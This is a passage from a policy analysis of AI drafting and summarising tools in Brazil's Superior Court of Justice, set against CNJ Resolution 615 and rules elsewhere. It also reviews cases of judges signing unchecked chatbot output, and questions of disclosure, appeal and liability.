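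The court could plant errors in drafts to measure what share reviewers catch. An independent team would insert one mistake into each of 200 drafts, such as an omitted ground or a misquoted precedent, record whether the usual review found it, and correct any that were missed before the decision took effect. If reviewers caught 60%, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way. The result would replace one of the two guesses in the signed-errors calculation.

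A second draft works as a check only if its author has not seen the first. The judge can then focus on the cases where the two drafts reach different results. A second model could do this for every appeal at little cost, but it would miss many of the errors that models share, so people would still need to redraft a sample. Disagreement won't always mean the first draft was wrong. *Man and machine* cites studies of asylum and immigration cases in which judges' decisions varied greatly even though courts had assigned the cases at random. The sample would also show how often two people at the STJ disagree without any AI.

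Extra time on petitions from people in prison has the strongest moral case, but it would also take by far the most hours. The 955 hours in the table are more than half of a judge's working year. The court could limit the extra time to petitions in which the person is in custody, the draft refuses release, and either the second draft reaches a different result or the case raises a new point. If one petition in five qualified, each criminal-law judge would need about 24 working days a year, and the court would have to give them fewer other cases to make room.

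Posner and Saran suggest a more radical arrangement, in which AI resolves some low-stakes disputes that only require applying rules mechanically, and human judges review the results, much as courts review the decisions of government agencies. For an appeal filed a day late, this would at least be more candid than having a judge sign a machine draft within seconds. It would be fair only if the losing party could easily get a human to read the file. An STJ internal appeal is a poor substitute because it has costs and a low success rate.

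## What the rules allow courts to hand to AI

The CNJ's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) bans Brazilian courts from using a language model to decide cases without a judge's guidance, verification and review. Courts therefore could not adopt the arrangement that Posner and Saran suggest if judges reviewed the AI's rulings only after a party complained. The resolution does allow software to sort an appeal, group it with others, summarise it and draft the ruling, and the court that uses the software normally decides how risky it is.

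The CNJ approved the text unanimously on 18 February 2025, according to the regional labour court of Paraná (TRT-9, 2025), and it took effect that July. It binds the STJ and the courts below it, but not the STF, which held in 2005 that the CNJ has no authority over it or its justices. The STF therefore decides how far to apply these rules to VICTOR, VitórIA and MARIA, although the same person, currently Fachin, presides over both the STF and the CNJ.

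### From Resolution 332 to Resolution 615

The earlier rules, Resolution 332/2020, predate language models in courts. They required courts to register their AI models and tell users about them, and they favoured tools that could show the steps behind a result. They had no risk classes. They discouraged AI in criminal matters generally, above all for suggesting decisions.

Resolution 615 replaced that general discouragement with rules for particular tasks. It bans some predictions about people and puts software that classifies conduct as a crime in the high-risk class, but a summary of a habeas corpus petition is in the same low-risk class as a summary of a bank appeal. The change loosened the rules for the STJ's criminal chambers, whose cases often decide whether someone stays in prison.

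The new text added risk classes, impact assessments, a national committee and a chapter on generative AI. It kept Sinapses, the national register of court AI. Sinapses began in 2017 as a tool of the state court of Rondônia, and the CNJ adapted it for national use at the end of 2018, according to IDP's *Mapeando riscos da IA no Poder Judiciário brasileiro*.

### What the text requires of the human

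Article 2 makes human supervision at every stage of a tool's life one of the foundations of the rules, but exempts auxiliary tools that automate procedural work or support decisions. Nearly all the software in an appeal court supports decisions, so a literal reading would exempt it. Article 3 calls for supervision that is "effective, periodic and adequate" and lets courts adjust it to the risk and the degree of automation.

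Later articles are firmer, starting with article 32, which requires that users be able to review and correct the software's output, see the premises and method behind it, and reject it. Under article 34, court systems must require human supervision and let the judge change anything the AI produces, "where applicable". Logos can probably meet the requirement for changes, because staff edit its drafts as ordinary text. Showing users the method is harder, since the explanation a language model generates for its output may not be accurate. Showing the passages it worked from would be a reasonable substitute.

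The resolution's chapter on generative AI requires the judge to guide, interpret, verify and review, and holds the judge fully responsible for the decision and the information in it. It does not define those four verbs. Verifying a draft could mean opening every citation, which STJ judges do not have time to do. If it only means checking that the result looks right, almost any sign-off would meet the requirement.

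### Four banned uses

Article 10 bans four kinds of tool outright, whatever safeguards a court adds.

A court may not use software if people cannot review its results, or if it makes users depend absolutely on its result, with no way to change it. The ban depends on what the software permits, so a drafting tool complies if the judge can edit the text, even if the judge never does.

Courts also may not base decisions on tools that assess people's traits or behaviour to predict crimes or reoffending. A judge hearing a habeas corpus petition may still consider whether the prisoner is likely to reoffend, but may not rely on a machine's score to decide this. The same item bans basing decisions in labour cases on predictions from personal profiles.

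Article 10 also prohibits ranking people by behaviour, social situation or personality to assess how plausible their claims or testimony are. This could limit tools against abusive litigation, one of the uses Fachin has defended. The article appears to prohibit software that marks a new claim as doubtful because the claimant has sued before, since that ranks a person, but not software that finds 400 copies of one petition, since that compares documents. A tool that identifies litigants' patterns of behaviour without rating their claims falls between these two cases, and the annex generally treats it as high risk.

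The last ban covers recognising emotions from biometric patterns, such as a witness's face or voice. It has little effect on the top courts, which mostly work from documents.

### The steps of an appeal on the risk lists

The annex lists five high-risk uses (AR1 to AR5) and eight low-risk uses (BR1 to BR8). AR4 matters most for appeals. It covers "conclusive judgments" on how a legal rule or precedent applies to concrete facts. The table applies the lists to each step.

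| Step | Low-risk entry | What could make it high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | BR1, extracting information to classify cases | The software concludes that an appeal is inadmissible |
| Grouping and matching | BR1, grouping cases; BR2, detecting relevant precedents | The software concludes that a precedent decides this appeal |
| Summary | BR1, summarising documents | The software weighs the evidence instead of reporting it |
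| Draft | BR4, producing supporting text on the judge's instructions | The software chooses the result |

Each low-risk entry in the table has a condition. A responsible person must supervise sorting and summaries, and precedent detection must not replace human assessment. For drafts, the judge must supervise the drafting and produce the final version, and the text must follow the judge's instructions, especially on preliminary questions and the merits.

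A court must register a high-risk tool before developing it. It must then assess the tool's impact on fundamental rights, publish the conclusions, log the tool's operation where technically possible and audit it regularly. For a low-risk tool, the court files a short entry in Sinapses before putting it into use and reviews it from time to time.

A high-risk rating has a bigger consequence under articles 19 and 20, which ban private or external language models for high-risk purposes. Leite reported that Logos used OpenAI's GPT-4o at launch. If Logos drafts counted as high risk, the STJ would have to run its own model or argue that an outside company's model stops being external once the court has built its own application around it. A low-risk rating avoids this problem, and article 9 leaves the first rating to the court that develops or buys the tool, so that court has a strong reason to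 choose the lower class.

### Where supporting becomes deciding

The condition on drafts suits a judge who has decided an appeal and wants help writing it up, but at the STJ, staff usually give Logos the commands. A draft made on a staff member's own initiative meets the wording of BR4 only if the judge's general instructions to the chambers count. They probably have to count, because no STJ judge could instruct the staff separately on every Logos draft. A judge could, however, write standing instructions for each common type of appeal.

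The annex can also give the less fair command a lower risk rating. Suppose the judge has told staff to refuse the bank customer's appeal, and they ask Logos to explain why it would require the court to re-examine evidence. The draft is low risk because the judge chose the result. If they instead ask the fairer question of whether the appeal would require that, Logos must reach a conclusion about how a rule applies to a case, which is much closer to AR4. Asking only for the best argument on each side, without a conclusion, would avoid AR4.

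Read strictly, the annex would also put some simple tasks in the wrong risk category. Software that reports the filing date and the deadline is extracting information, which is low risk. If it adds that the appeal is late, it is applying a legal rule to a fact, which would be high risk even though the conclusion is easy to check. A summary that leaves out the customer's best argument would still be low risk. The lists classify tasks by their legal form and take little account of how likely an error is or who would notice it.

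BR5 widens the gap further by making preparatory work for a high-risk task low risk, so a court could describe nearly any draft as preparation for the judge's decision. The Rio de Janeiro judges' school seems comfortable with a broad reading. Queiroz (2026) reports in *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA* that the school's manual accepts AI in practically every stage of preparing a decision, from first analysis of the case to revision of the judgment.

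Barboza and Buss (2026) argue in *Quem decide o que o juiz vê?* that the resolution still leaves decisive stages of judging uncontrolled. The annex's low-risk list supports their argument. Selecting the passages, precedents and arguments that reach the judge narrows the decision before the judge makes it, and the annex places most of that selection in the low-risk class, which has the lightest duties.

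A better test would be whether a wrong output could change the result without the judge noticing. Under this test, a wrong document label that an analyst checks would stay low risk, but a summary that everyone handling the case reads instead of the appeal would not. The committee can already move toward this test, because article 17 requires it to consider how hard a harmful result would be to reverse and how opaque the tool is.

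### What courts have registered and checked

The committee got its first broad picture from a survey it discussed on 5 December 2025. According to the minutes of that meeting, the CNJ's *Ata n. 2429823* (2025), Sinapses held 55 projects by then, but most projects were still missing from it, or their courts showed no intention of registering them. The courts had rated most of their projects low risk. Most courts had either not assessed whether they complied with the resolution or were still adapting to it.

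The survey also covered how courts got their tools and what they recorded:

- 53% used licences the institution had bought, 23% used their own systems, and 20% used personal accounts, free or paid.
- 28% had no automatic record of AI use in judicial decisions, and 23% did not record it specifically.
- 44% of courts had no repository of prompts.

About half the respondents lacked the automatic log that article 19 requires when a judge or staff member uses generative AI to help write a ruling, assuming the two groups without a specific record don't overlap. The log is often the only trace of AI use, because judges may choose whether to mention AI in the text and only 5.5% do so systematically, according to CNJ data in Motta's *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (2026).

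These figures predate the March 2026 deadline for courts to adapt existing projects, so they cannot show how many courts are breaking the rules today. They are also of little use for assessing the STJ, because the committee had sent the project survey to state courts, federal regional courts and regional labour courts, according to the CNJ's *Ata n. 2395889* (2025).

The December minutes mention no completed audit and no tool that the committee had reclassified. The committee got detailed voting rules only in April 2026, nine months after the resolution took effect. The CNJ's *Portaria Presidência nº 166 de 23 de abril de 2026* (2026) requires an absolute majority of voting members to raise a tool's risk class, but only a simple majority of those present to lower it.

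The CNJ's *Resolução nº 674, de 25 de março de 2026* (2026) has so far changed only the committee's membership, raising the number of CNJ councillors on it from two to three. If the other categories split evenly between full members and alternates, the committee has 11 voting members. Six would have to agree to raise a rating, but four could lower one if only six attended the meeting. Representatives of the bar, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society may speak but not vote.

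If there are signs that a tool has violated fundamental rights, the bar and the public prosecutors may read its impact assessment and petition the committee for an audit. The committee's president cannot dismiss the petition alone, so they can still force a discussion. But courts have to prepare impact assessments only for high-risk tools, so there may be none for drafting software that a court has rated low risk.

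Article 18 requires the committee to publish an annual report with the results of audits and impact assessments. That report should list any tool the committee has reclassified, with reasons. Without this list, outsiders can't tell whether the courts rated their tools correctly or whether the ratings were never checked.

### The European Union's wider high-risk class

The EU's AI Act treats a system as high risk if it is intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to concrete facts. This category is much broader than Brazil's "conclusive judgments", because it includes tools that assist research without drawing conclusions. A system that summarises an appeal for a judge would initially be classed as high risk in the EU and low risk in Brazil.

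The Act's recitals exclude from the high-risk category purely ancillary administrative work that does not affect justice in individual cases, such as communication between staff or anonymising rulings. Article 6 also exempts systems that perform narrow procedural tasks, improve work a person has finished, detect departures from earlier decision patterns, or prepare for an assessment. Brazil's low-risk list closely resembles these exemptions, but the European ones apply only if the system poses no significant risk of harm, including by materially influencing the outcome, and never if it profiles people.

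That condition affects court tools differently. The French Court of Cassation's routing classifier probably performs a narrow procedural task. The status of Stuttgart's OLGA would depend on whether an error in the facts it extracts could influence a ruling. A tool like Logos, which drafts the reasons for a ruling, could hardly qualify for an exemption.

European courts do not have to meet the high-risk requirements yet. The requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that year moved the date for systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated). One reason for the delay was that the standards bodies missed deadlines for the technical standards in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

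Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only gained time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, so she would probably not want Brazil to copy it. A court might prefer Brazil's lighter duties for the same reason. Brazil could also choose something between a wide class with heavy duties and a narrow one with light duties, such as requiring error testing for summaries and drafts without imposing every high-risk obligation on them.

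National market surveillance authorities will enforce the Act. They can take action against a non-compliant system but may not interfere with courts acting in their judicial capacity. They could therefore examine a drafting tool's documentation and tests, but not a judge's use of it in a particular appeal.

### Binding rules in Colombia and Kerala

Colombia's rules began with an appeal over the medical costs of a child with autism. In 2023 the Cartagena judge deciding the appeal asked ChatGPT whether the law exempted the child from certain fees and included the answers in the ruling. The Constitutional Court reviewed the case in ruling T-323 of 2024 and found no violation of due process, because the judge had reached the decision and worked out the reasons for it before consulting the chatbot.

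T-323 depends on whether the judge reached a result before using the AI tool, much as Brazil's BR4 depends on whose instructions the software follows. A judge can easily claim this afterwards, but it is hard to prove unless someone recorded a provisional result before opening the tool. The court accepted AI for administrative work and for help with texts, subject to checking, but would not let it replace a judge's reasoning or assessment of the evidence. It also told the judicial council, which administers Colombia's courts, to issue guidelines, and the council did so in December 2024 in a formal act addressed to judges and staff. A separate national commission handles judicial discipline.

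The Kerala High Court in India issued a stricter policy in July 2025. It bans the use of AI to reach findings, reliefs, orders or judgments, allows only approved tools and requires courts to log every use, including how a person verified the output. Breaches can lead to disciplinary action. An AI draft that includes reasons and a result, as in Brazil, would be very hard to reconcile with this policy.

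The policy covers Kerala's district courts but not the High Court that wrote it. Trial judges there face tighter limits than the appeal judges who review their decisions, which makes some sense because trial judges establish the facts. In November 2025 the Supreme Court of India's research centre published a white paper recommending secure in-house tools, ethics committees and audit trails, but courts don't have to follow it.

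### Advice in England, the United States and from UNESCO

Guidance for judges in England and Wales describes summarising long texts as a potentially useful task for AI and advises against relying on it for legal research or analysis. Judges remain personally responsible for everything issued in their name. In 2025 Christopher McNall, a tax tribunal judge, used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the papers in a dispute over disclosure of documents. He treated the summaries as a first draft, checked them and did no legal research with the tool. This was a sensible reading of the guidance, but he had only one modest application to decide.

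The US federal courts' administrative office issued interim guidance on AI in July 2025. Judges and staff may experiment with AI tools, but the office asks them to verify the output and cautions against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases. It also encourages each court to write its own policy, so two federal appeals courts can differ on which tasks count as summarizing and which count as deciding.

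UNESCO's guidelines for courts, published in December 2025, set out 15 principles, including human oversight, auditability and proportionality. They are most useful as a checklist for countries still writing rules.

| Rules | Summaries | Drafts with reasons | Force and enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Resolution 615 | Low risk | Low risk on the judge's instructions | Binding except on the STF; courts and the CNJ |
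| EU AI Act | High risk unless exempt | High risk | Binding, applies from December 2027; national authorities |
| Colombia | Allowed with checking | AI may not replace the judge's reasoning | Binding; judicial council and disciplinary commission |
| Kerala | Approved tools, with a log | No AI findings, orders or judgments | Binding on district courts; the High Court |
| England and Wales | Potentially useful | Legal analysis not recommended | Advice; no dedicated enforcer |
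| US federal courts | Allowed with verification | Deciding should stay with judges | Interim advice; each court's own policy |
| UNESCO | Allowed with human oversight | Decision should stay with judges | Advice; no enforcer |

In all seven, a person has to make the final decision. They differ much more over what the software may do just before that, and binding rules are not always stricter than non-binding ones. For example, England's advice is more cautious about legal analysis than Brazil's binding resolution.

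Brazilian practice also mixes the two kinds of rule. The CNJ's 2026 guidance on hidden instructions only proposes measures, while individual courts can go further than the resolution. In July 2026 the state court of Amazonas required judges and staff to declare any AI use that influences the content of a decision, according to *Uso de IA na justiça do Amazonas precisará ser declarado* (Júnior, 2026). Those who don't may face a warning or disciplinary proceedings. The duty does not cover text correction, translation, routine procedural orders or "organisational" summaries, so the court will have to decide which summaries count as organisational.

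### Supervision without a measure

Every rule in the table depends on human review, but most don't require courts to check how well that review works. Brazil's automatic log records that someone used AI in a ruling, but it need not record whether anyone opened the case file, how much of the draft changed or how long the judge spent on it. Article 13 requires a record of the degree of human supervision only for high-risk tools, so it doesn't cover most summaries and drafts. Most of the projects in the CNJ's survey had no defined indicators of performance or impact.

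Courts therefore rely largely on what judges report about themselves. In *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle* (Galf, 2026), Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, a first-instance judge in São Paulo, said that his team's use of AI was far from blind delegation and that he had always insisted on checking everything. He may well be right about his own court, but a judge who checks very little could say the same, and under the present rules the records for both would be almost identical.

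A related objection concerns who supervises. *A transparência no uso de IA generativa pelo Judiciário* (Brochado and Soares, 2026) discusses the limits of judicial self-regulation. Under Resolution 615, courts rate their own tools and a committee reviews the ratings. Court users' representatives on the committee cannot vote. The committee is advisory and monitors breaches, but it has no disciplinary power. It can set deadlines for corrections and report a problem to the body with power to act, and the full CNJ can overturn its decisions.

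Judging by the resolution and the committee's minutes, the regulators want control to be proportionate and to respect the courts' autonomy. Judges stay fully responsible, courts must train their users, and serious incidents must be reported to the committee within 72 hours. The committee also plans to rebuild Sinapses so that courts update their entries continuously instead of answering yearly surveys. When the CNJ approved the rules, its then president, Luís Roberto Barroso, said they could still be corrected before taking effect, according to TRT-9.

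Judges' autonomy is a good reason not to time them individually or punish those who accept many drafts. A chambers with thousands of identical appeals should accept most of the drafts, and a target for corrections would only encourage pointless edits. Autonomy is a weaker reason against publishing figures for a whole court. The judge's responsibility does not replace measurement either, because it has an effect only after someone finds an error.

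A court can ask for more, as Kerala does by requiring its log to include how a person verified the output. But a written note that someone checked a draft can also become a formality, so the CNJ would do better to collect what the software can record by itself. For each draft, the system could save the model's version, the version the judge signed and whether the user opened the cited documents. A court could then publish totals by type of appeal, and the committee could choose its first audits from the categories where people almost never changed the drafts.

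## Disclosure, challenge and responsibility when a decision goes wrong

A court's records of its AI use protect litigants only if someone outside the judge's chambers can see them. Suppose the STJ has refused the bank customer's appeal on the ground that it would require re-examining evidence. Her lawyer had argued a point of law, the duty to disclose fees, and the decision never mentions it. The lawyer suspects that a language model summarised the appeal badly and that nobody checked the original.

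### What the customer can find out

An appellant in Brazil probably can't tell from the decision whether AI was used on her appeal, since judges may choose whether to mention it and few do so regularly. The National Council of Justice (CNJ) requires courts to tell the public that they use AI, but notices and explanatory guides are enough to comply. Electronic case systems must also list the models in use and their versions on the main screen. She could learn from these disclosures that the Superior Court of Justice (STJ) has the AI tool Logos, but not whether anyone used it on her appeal.

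The court's internal log should contain the answer. Its stated purposes are statistics, monitoring and possible audits, and the rules give parties no right to see it. She could file a request under Brazil's access-to-information law, which gives public bodies 20 days to reply, plus another 10 if they give a reason for the delay. The reply could come too late, because she has only 15 working days (about three weeks) to file an internal appeal. The court might also refuse, arguing that the log reveals how the judge prepared the decision.

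Brazil's data protection law lets people ask for a review of decisions based solely on automated processing, but this is unlikely to help her either. A judge signed the refusal, so the court can reply that the decision was not solely automated, however briefly the judge looked at it.

The bar association, prosecutors, public defenders and government lawyers have more access, and may see a tool's settings and the audit and monitoring reports on it. They could learn from these reports that Logos often leaves out a certain kind of argument, but not what happened in a particular case.

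### What she can ask for

The customer can challenge the decision without proving that anyone used AI. The table gives the main options in a civil case.

| Request | Deadline | Who decides | What she has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction of the decision | 5 working days | The judge who signed it | An omission, contradiction, unclear passage or material error |
| Internal appeal | 15 working days | A panel, unless the judge reconsiders first | Why the stated reasons for refusal are wrong |
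| Extraordinary appeal | 15 working days | The STF, if the appeal gets that far | A constitutional question with general repercussion |
| Action to set aside a final ruling | 2 years | Usually the court that last ruled on the merits | A serious defect listed in the code, such as a clear breach of law |

Her best argument is that the decision does not answer the paragraph about disclosure, which she can show by putting the two side by side. Adding that software may have caused the omission would not strengthen the argument much and could divert attention to something she can't prove. Leftover chatbot text or a non-existent precedent would be different, because either is evidence that nobody checked the draft properly.

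The panel can annul the refusal for lack of reasons, but the case may then go back to the same chambers. The code also forbids a rapporteur to reject an internal appeal by merely repeating the original reasons. In 2025 the STJ interpreted this rule narrowly, allowing repetition when the party raises no new and relevant argument. Language models weaken the rule further because staff can use them to reword the same reasons in seconds, so a reply that looks new may still not address the disclosure argument.

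### No court above

An appeal court can correct a trial judge who makes the same mistake, but the STJ's mistakes are much harder to correct. The STF hears only constitutional questions, and it has held that whether an appeal to another court is admissible is not one. If the STJ wrongly refuses an appeal and its own panel upholds the refusal, the decision is therefore usually final. The STF has also held, in Theme 339, that the constitution requires reasons but not a detailed answer to every argument.

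No court can reverse the STF. The CNJ has no authority over it, and only the Senate can remove its justices. *Supreme robot* (Kirtschig and Olsen, 2023) examines the STF's accountability when it uses AI to identify general repercussion. It proposes transparency, regulation by representative institutions and following the CNJ's rules of the time. Regulation by Congress would at least come from outside the court, but the STF would have the last word on whether the law was constitutional.

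A court of last resort also gets less information about its errors. Lower courts can learn from the share of their rulings that higher courts overturn, but the STJ has only a limited version of this check and the STF has none. If the STJ later changes its interpretation of the law, the change helps future litigants but usually not those who already lost under the old one.

### An annulled conviction and its reinstatement

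The best-known annulment over a judge's use of AI comes from Chubut, a province in southern Argentina. In June 2025 a first-instance judge there sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for robbery. The judgment included a chatbot's statement that the text was ready to copy and paste, just above the part rejecting the man's objections to the two main pieces of evidence, security camera footage and an expert's comparison of the images.

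In *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel annulled a man's conviction and ordered a new trial. He had appealed over the evidence and the sentence, not over AI, but the appeal judges noticed a leftover line of AI output. The chamber held that the judge had kept no record of the prompt or of what the software did, so neither the parties nor the appeal court could trace the reasoning. The leftover line was evidence of poor checking, and the text included names that the province's AI guidelines required the judge to protect. The chamber concluded that the judge had probably delegated the decision to the software.

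Prosecutors appealed the annulment, and the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed it on 13 March 2026, five months after it was issued. In *Provincia del Chubut c/ PAYALEF, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*, the court held that a judgment can be annulled only for a substantial violation of a constitutional guarantee or concrete harm to a party. The AI guidelines are binding on judges, but breaking them does not by itself invalidate a judgment. Appeal courts review the reasons a judge gives. The deliberation behind those reasons is secret, and judges need not account for the materials they used. The court sent the case to different appeal judges to decide the original complaints about the evidence and the sentence.

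The reversal sensibly limits when a conviction can be annulled. Under the Esquel chamber's approach, a well-reasoned conviction could be annulled because the judge kept poor notes, and victims could have to face another trial. But the higher court made it hard for anyone to prove the harm it requires for annulment. It said the Esquel judges should have accepted that the reasons belonged to the judge who signed them. That was the point in doubt, and the court gave the defendant no way to find out whether it was true. It also did not discuss the provision, cited by the Esquel chamber, that invalidates acts a judge has delegated to subordinate staff.

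As a middle course, the appeal court could decide the affected question afresh whenever there is clear evidence of unchecked AI text. In this case, the new appeal judges could examine the footage and the expert report themselves. At the STJ, the equivalent would be for a judge from another chambers to read the appeal in full.

An appeal chamber in Morón, Argentina, applied a similar test after finding that a lawyer had left fragments of a chatbot conversation in an appeal, according to Diario Judicial's *Podes usar IA y ganar el juicio igual* (2026). It held that AI use is not a separate ground of nullity, and that the consequences depend on the quality of the arguments and on whether anyone suffered harm. El Derecho's *Uso indebido de la IA en resoluciones judiciales y actos procesales* gathers lawyers' views on Spain's lack of a clear procedural framework for these questions.

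### Orders that judges withdrew or corrected

Two US federal trial judges withdrew or replaced their orders in July 2025. In New Jersey, Julien Neals had refused to dismiss a securities lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. He withdrew his opinion after a lawyer pointed out that it contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. In Mississippi, Henry Wingate had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in public education. He replaced his order after the state's lawyers found that it named people who were not parties and misquoted the law.

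The public learned the cause only in October, when both judges answered questions from the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee. An intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT for research, and a clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual review was complete.

In Brazil, a first-instance federal judge signed a ruling in 2023 that cited STJ precedents ChatGPT had invented. The losing side's lawyer searched for them and could not find them. The judge called it a mistake, blamed the workload and said a member of staff had prepared the text. The CNJ opened an inquiry in November 2023, but it is unclear how it ended.

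These were all first-instance rulings, and the errors were found because they were easy to check. A lawyer at the STJ can look up a suspicious citation as easily as one in a trial court. A court of last resort can also withdraw its own order, as the US judges did. But no appeal court sits above it, so a losing party has to persuade the judges who made the mistake.

A closer comparison comes from Chile, where a panel of the Santiago Court of Appeals issued a ruling on 6 October 2026 on a debt of about US$54,600 with the AI prompt still in the text. According to La Prensa Austral's *Escándalo en tribunales* (2026), the prompt told the software to act as an appeal judge and write the reasons for "rejecting/granting" the appeal. The unfilled choice suggests a reusable template in which the user inserts the result and the software supplies reasons for it. Three people had signed the ruling, according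 to CNN Chile's *¿SentencIA?* (2026), so the signatures did not guarantee that anyone had read the text.

The panel issued a correction and upheld the lower court's decision. A correction removes the embarrassing text but doesn't show whether the judges had considered the appeal before they signed. A fresh decision by three other judges would have been a better response to the debtor.

More cases soon followed in Chile, where Miranda Lozano (2026), in *Aquí tienes la parte considerativa y resolutiva*, found chatbot replies pasted word for word into nine rulings by various courts. That count includes only rulings in which someone forgot to delete the text that revealed the chatbot's use. The Esquel chamber acknowledged that it would never have discovered the judge's use of AI without the leftover line.

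### Should courts tell the parties?

Supporters of disclosure argue that people can't contest something they don't know about. In February 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court, a trial court, began testing Learned Hand, an AI assistant that researches the law, summarises motions and helps draft provisional rulings. CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026) reports that the court has to disclose AI use only when software wrote a document entirely. A judge could therefore change one sentence of an AI-written document and not have to disclose that AI was used.

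The court would not tell CalMatters whether parties knew about its tests of the software. A spokesperson said the tests used motions the court had already decided, but the contract also allows tests on live cases. The contract covers some criminal motions too, including challenges by people already convicted. One judge, speaking anonymously, feared colleagues would get stuck on the software's initial analysis.

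Valle and Moraes (2026), in *Critérios de decisão aplicados pelo Robô Victor no STF*, argue for openness on constitutional grounds. Brazil's constitution voids judgments that are not public and reasoned, and they argue that algorithmic decisions fall short of both requirements. They define these as decisions reached without human intervention, a definition that does not fit VICTOR if, as the STF says, analysts check its suggestions. Their argument is stronger for a draft that a judge signs without reading.

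A court can disclose that software summarised an appeal without revealing the judge's thinking. The prompt and the discarded drafts might reveal it, but the court could keep those confidential. This would address opponents' objection that drafting has always been confidential. Judges do not publish their clerks' memos or reveal which colleague suggested a phrase, and secrecy lets them test ideas and change their minds. The Chubut court relied on this when it linked secret deliberation to judicial independence.

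Another objection is that notices would invite endless challenges. STJ staff draft roughly 184,000 decisions a year with Logos. If notices led to one extra filing for every 20 of these decisions, the court would receive 9,200 more filings a year, or about 280 per judge. That would be a real burden, though small next to the court's total output. The Chubut test would also limit the number, because lawyers who know they must show harm have little reason to complain about AI use alone.

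Courts also have to decide what to disclose. A statement that a court used AI could mean that software corrected the spelling or that it drafted ten pages of reasons. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that the US judiciary has struggled even to define AI in its proposed rules and is close to shelving the project. Courts can avoid much of this difficulty by naming the task the software performed. A line such as "Software summarised the appeal and drafted the reasons" would be enough, and the case system could add it automatically from the log.

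The best argument against disclosure is that only the signed reasons matter. The losing party has little to complain about if they answer every argument correctly, whoever wrote them, and can object if they don't, without knowing the cause. The bank customer, for example, can see that the decision ignores her argument without a disclosure notice.

A notice may therefore add little for an individual appellant, but it would help lawyers as a group more. With notices on every decision, the bar could compare how often AI-assisted and other decisions leave arguments unanswered, and could warn its members if one type of appeal went wrong unusually often. Since disclosure takes little effort, courts should state what they used AI for in each case, but AI use alone should not be a reason to annul a decision.

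### Who answers for the mistake

The judge who signs a decision is responsible for it under both the CNJ's rules and the Chubut ruling. In practice, responsibility also depends on who can impose a penalty, who has money to pay and who controls the software. The table applies Brazilian law to an error in an STJ decision.

| Who | Discipline | Compensation | Control of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | CNJ | Repays the state, mainly for intent or fraud | Can stop using it in chambers |
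| Chambers staff | The court | Repay the state if at fault | Can reject a draft |
| Court administration | The court; the CNJ for judges who hold office in it | The state pays where the law allows | Can switch it off for everyone |
| Developers on the court's staff | The court | Repay the state if at fault | Can repair or withdraw a version |
| Outside supplier | None, only contract penalties | Pays the court if the contract provides for it | Can cut off access to its model |

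Discipline has to target careless work rather than a wrong result, because Brazilian judges are generally immune from punishment for the content of their decisions. Inspectors can show carelessness fairly easily if a ruling cites precedents that don't exist, but not if it only leaves out an argument. Brazil's law on the judiciary reserves the two lightest penalties, warning and censure, for first-instance judges, so the CNJ has only severe penalties for an STJ judge who signs drafts too quickly.

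Discipline often falls on staff first. In Santiago, the panel gave the clerk who had prepared the ruling 24 hours to submit a report. El Mostrador's *Corte de Santiago bajo polémica por uso de IA* (2026) describes him as a substitute and reports possible disciplinary proceedings. Asking him for an explanation was reasonable, but the judges who signed the ruling were supposed to catch his mistake. In Chubut, the province's highest court opened an ethics investigation into the judge, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1257*, and it can continue even though the annulment failed. Separating discipline from annulment is a good approach because the judge can face consequences without everyone else going through a retrial.

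Court administrators choose the tools and decide who may use them, but they get less attention. In August 2026, two months before the Santiago ruling, the president of Chile's Supreme Court wrote to the appeal courts to say that Microsoft's Copilot Chat was the only authorised platform. She cited its confidentiality and institutional environment, according to Cooperativa's *Poder Judicial asume, con "máxima cautela", el uso de la inteligenica artificial* (2026). Restricting staff to one product protects case files, but it does not ensure that anyone reads the draft. Cooperativa's *La IA obliga a órganos judiciales a ajustar sus políticas de trabajo* (2026) reports that by late October the Supreme Court and the public defender's office had both taken positions on AI use.

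In Los Angeles, the judges who will have to sign the results did not take part in the contract talks. According to CalMatters, even the chair of the court's technology committee had only recently learned that the tool might be used beyond civil cases. Judges can't fairly bear sole responsibility for a tool if administrators have not shared its contract terms and test results with them.

If the customer's appeal fails because of a bad summary, she is unlikely to receive any compensation. Brazil's constitution entitles people to compensation for a wrongful conviction or for time in prison beyond their sentence, but the STF has generally refused to hold the state liable for other judicial errors unless a law provides for it. The STJ could try to recover its own costs from a supplier, but it would have to prove that the model caused the error rather than a badly worded command or careless checking.

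The STJ can switch Logos off at any time. Under the CNJ's rules, a court that finds discriminatory bias in a tool must suspend or correct it, and must withdraw the tool if correction is impossible. The CNJ's AI committee can restrict commercial products, but for a court's own software it usually only sets deadlines for repairs. None of these rules requires a court to stop using a tool because it omits too many arguments. A court should set a limit on omissions before it comes to depend on the tool's output.

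### The records an auditor would need

To assign responsibility, an auditor has to find the step where the customer's argument disappeared. That would require the court to save the text at every stage, along with the exact command and model version.

| Last place the argument appears | Likely cause | Who should fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The original filing | Text recognition failed | Technology staff |
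| The extracted text | The search did not select the passage | Developers |
| The passages sent to the model | The model or the command left it out | Developers, or whoever wrote the command |
| The summary | The drafting step ignored it | Developers, staff and the judge |
| The machine's draft | A person deleted it | Staff and the judge |

The court has to save the output itself, because the model could give a different answer if run again, and the supplier may have retired the version that wrote the draft. At two megabytes of plain text per case, the records for all 261,117 Logos drafts would take up about half a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard disk.

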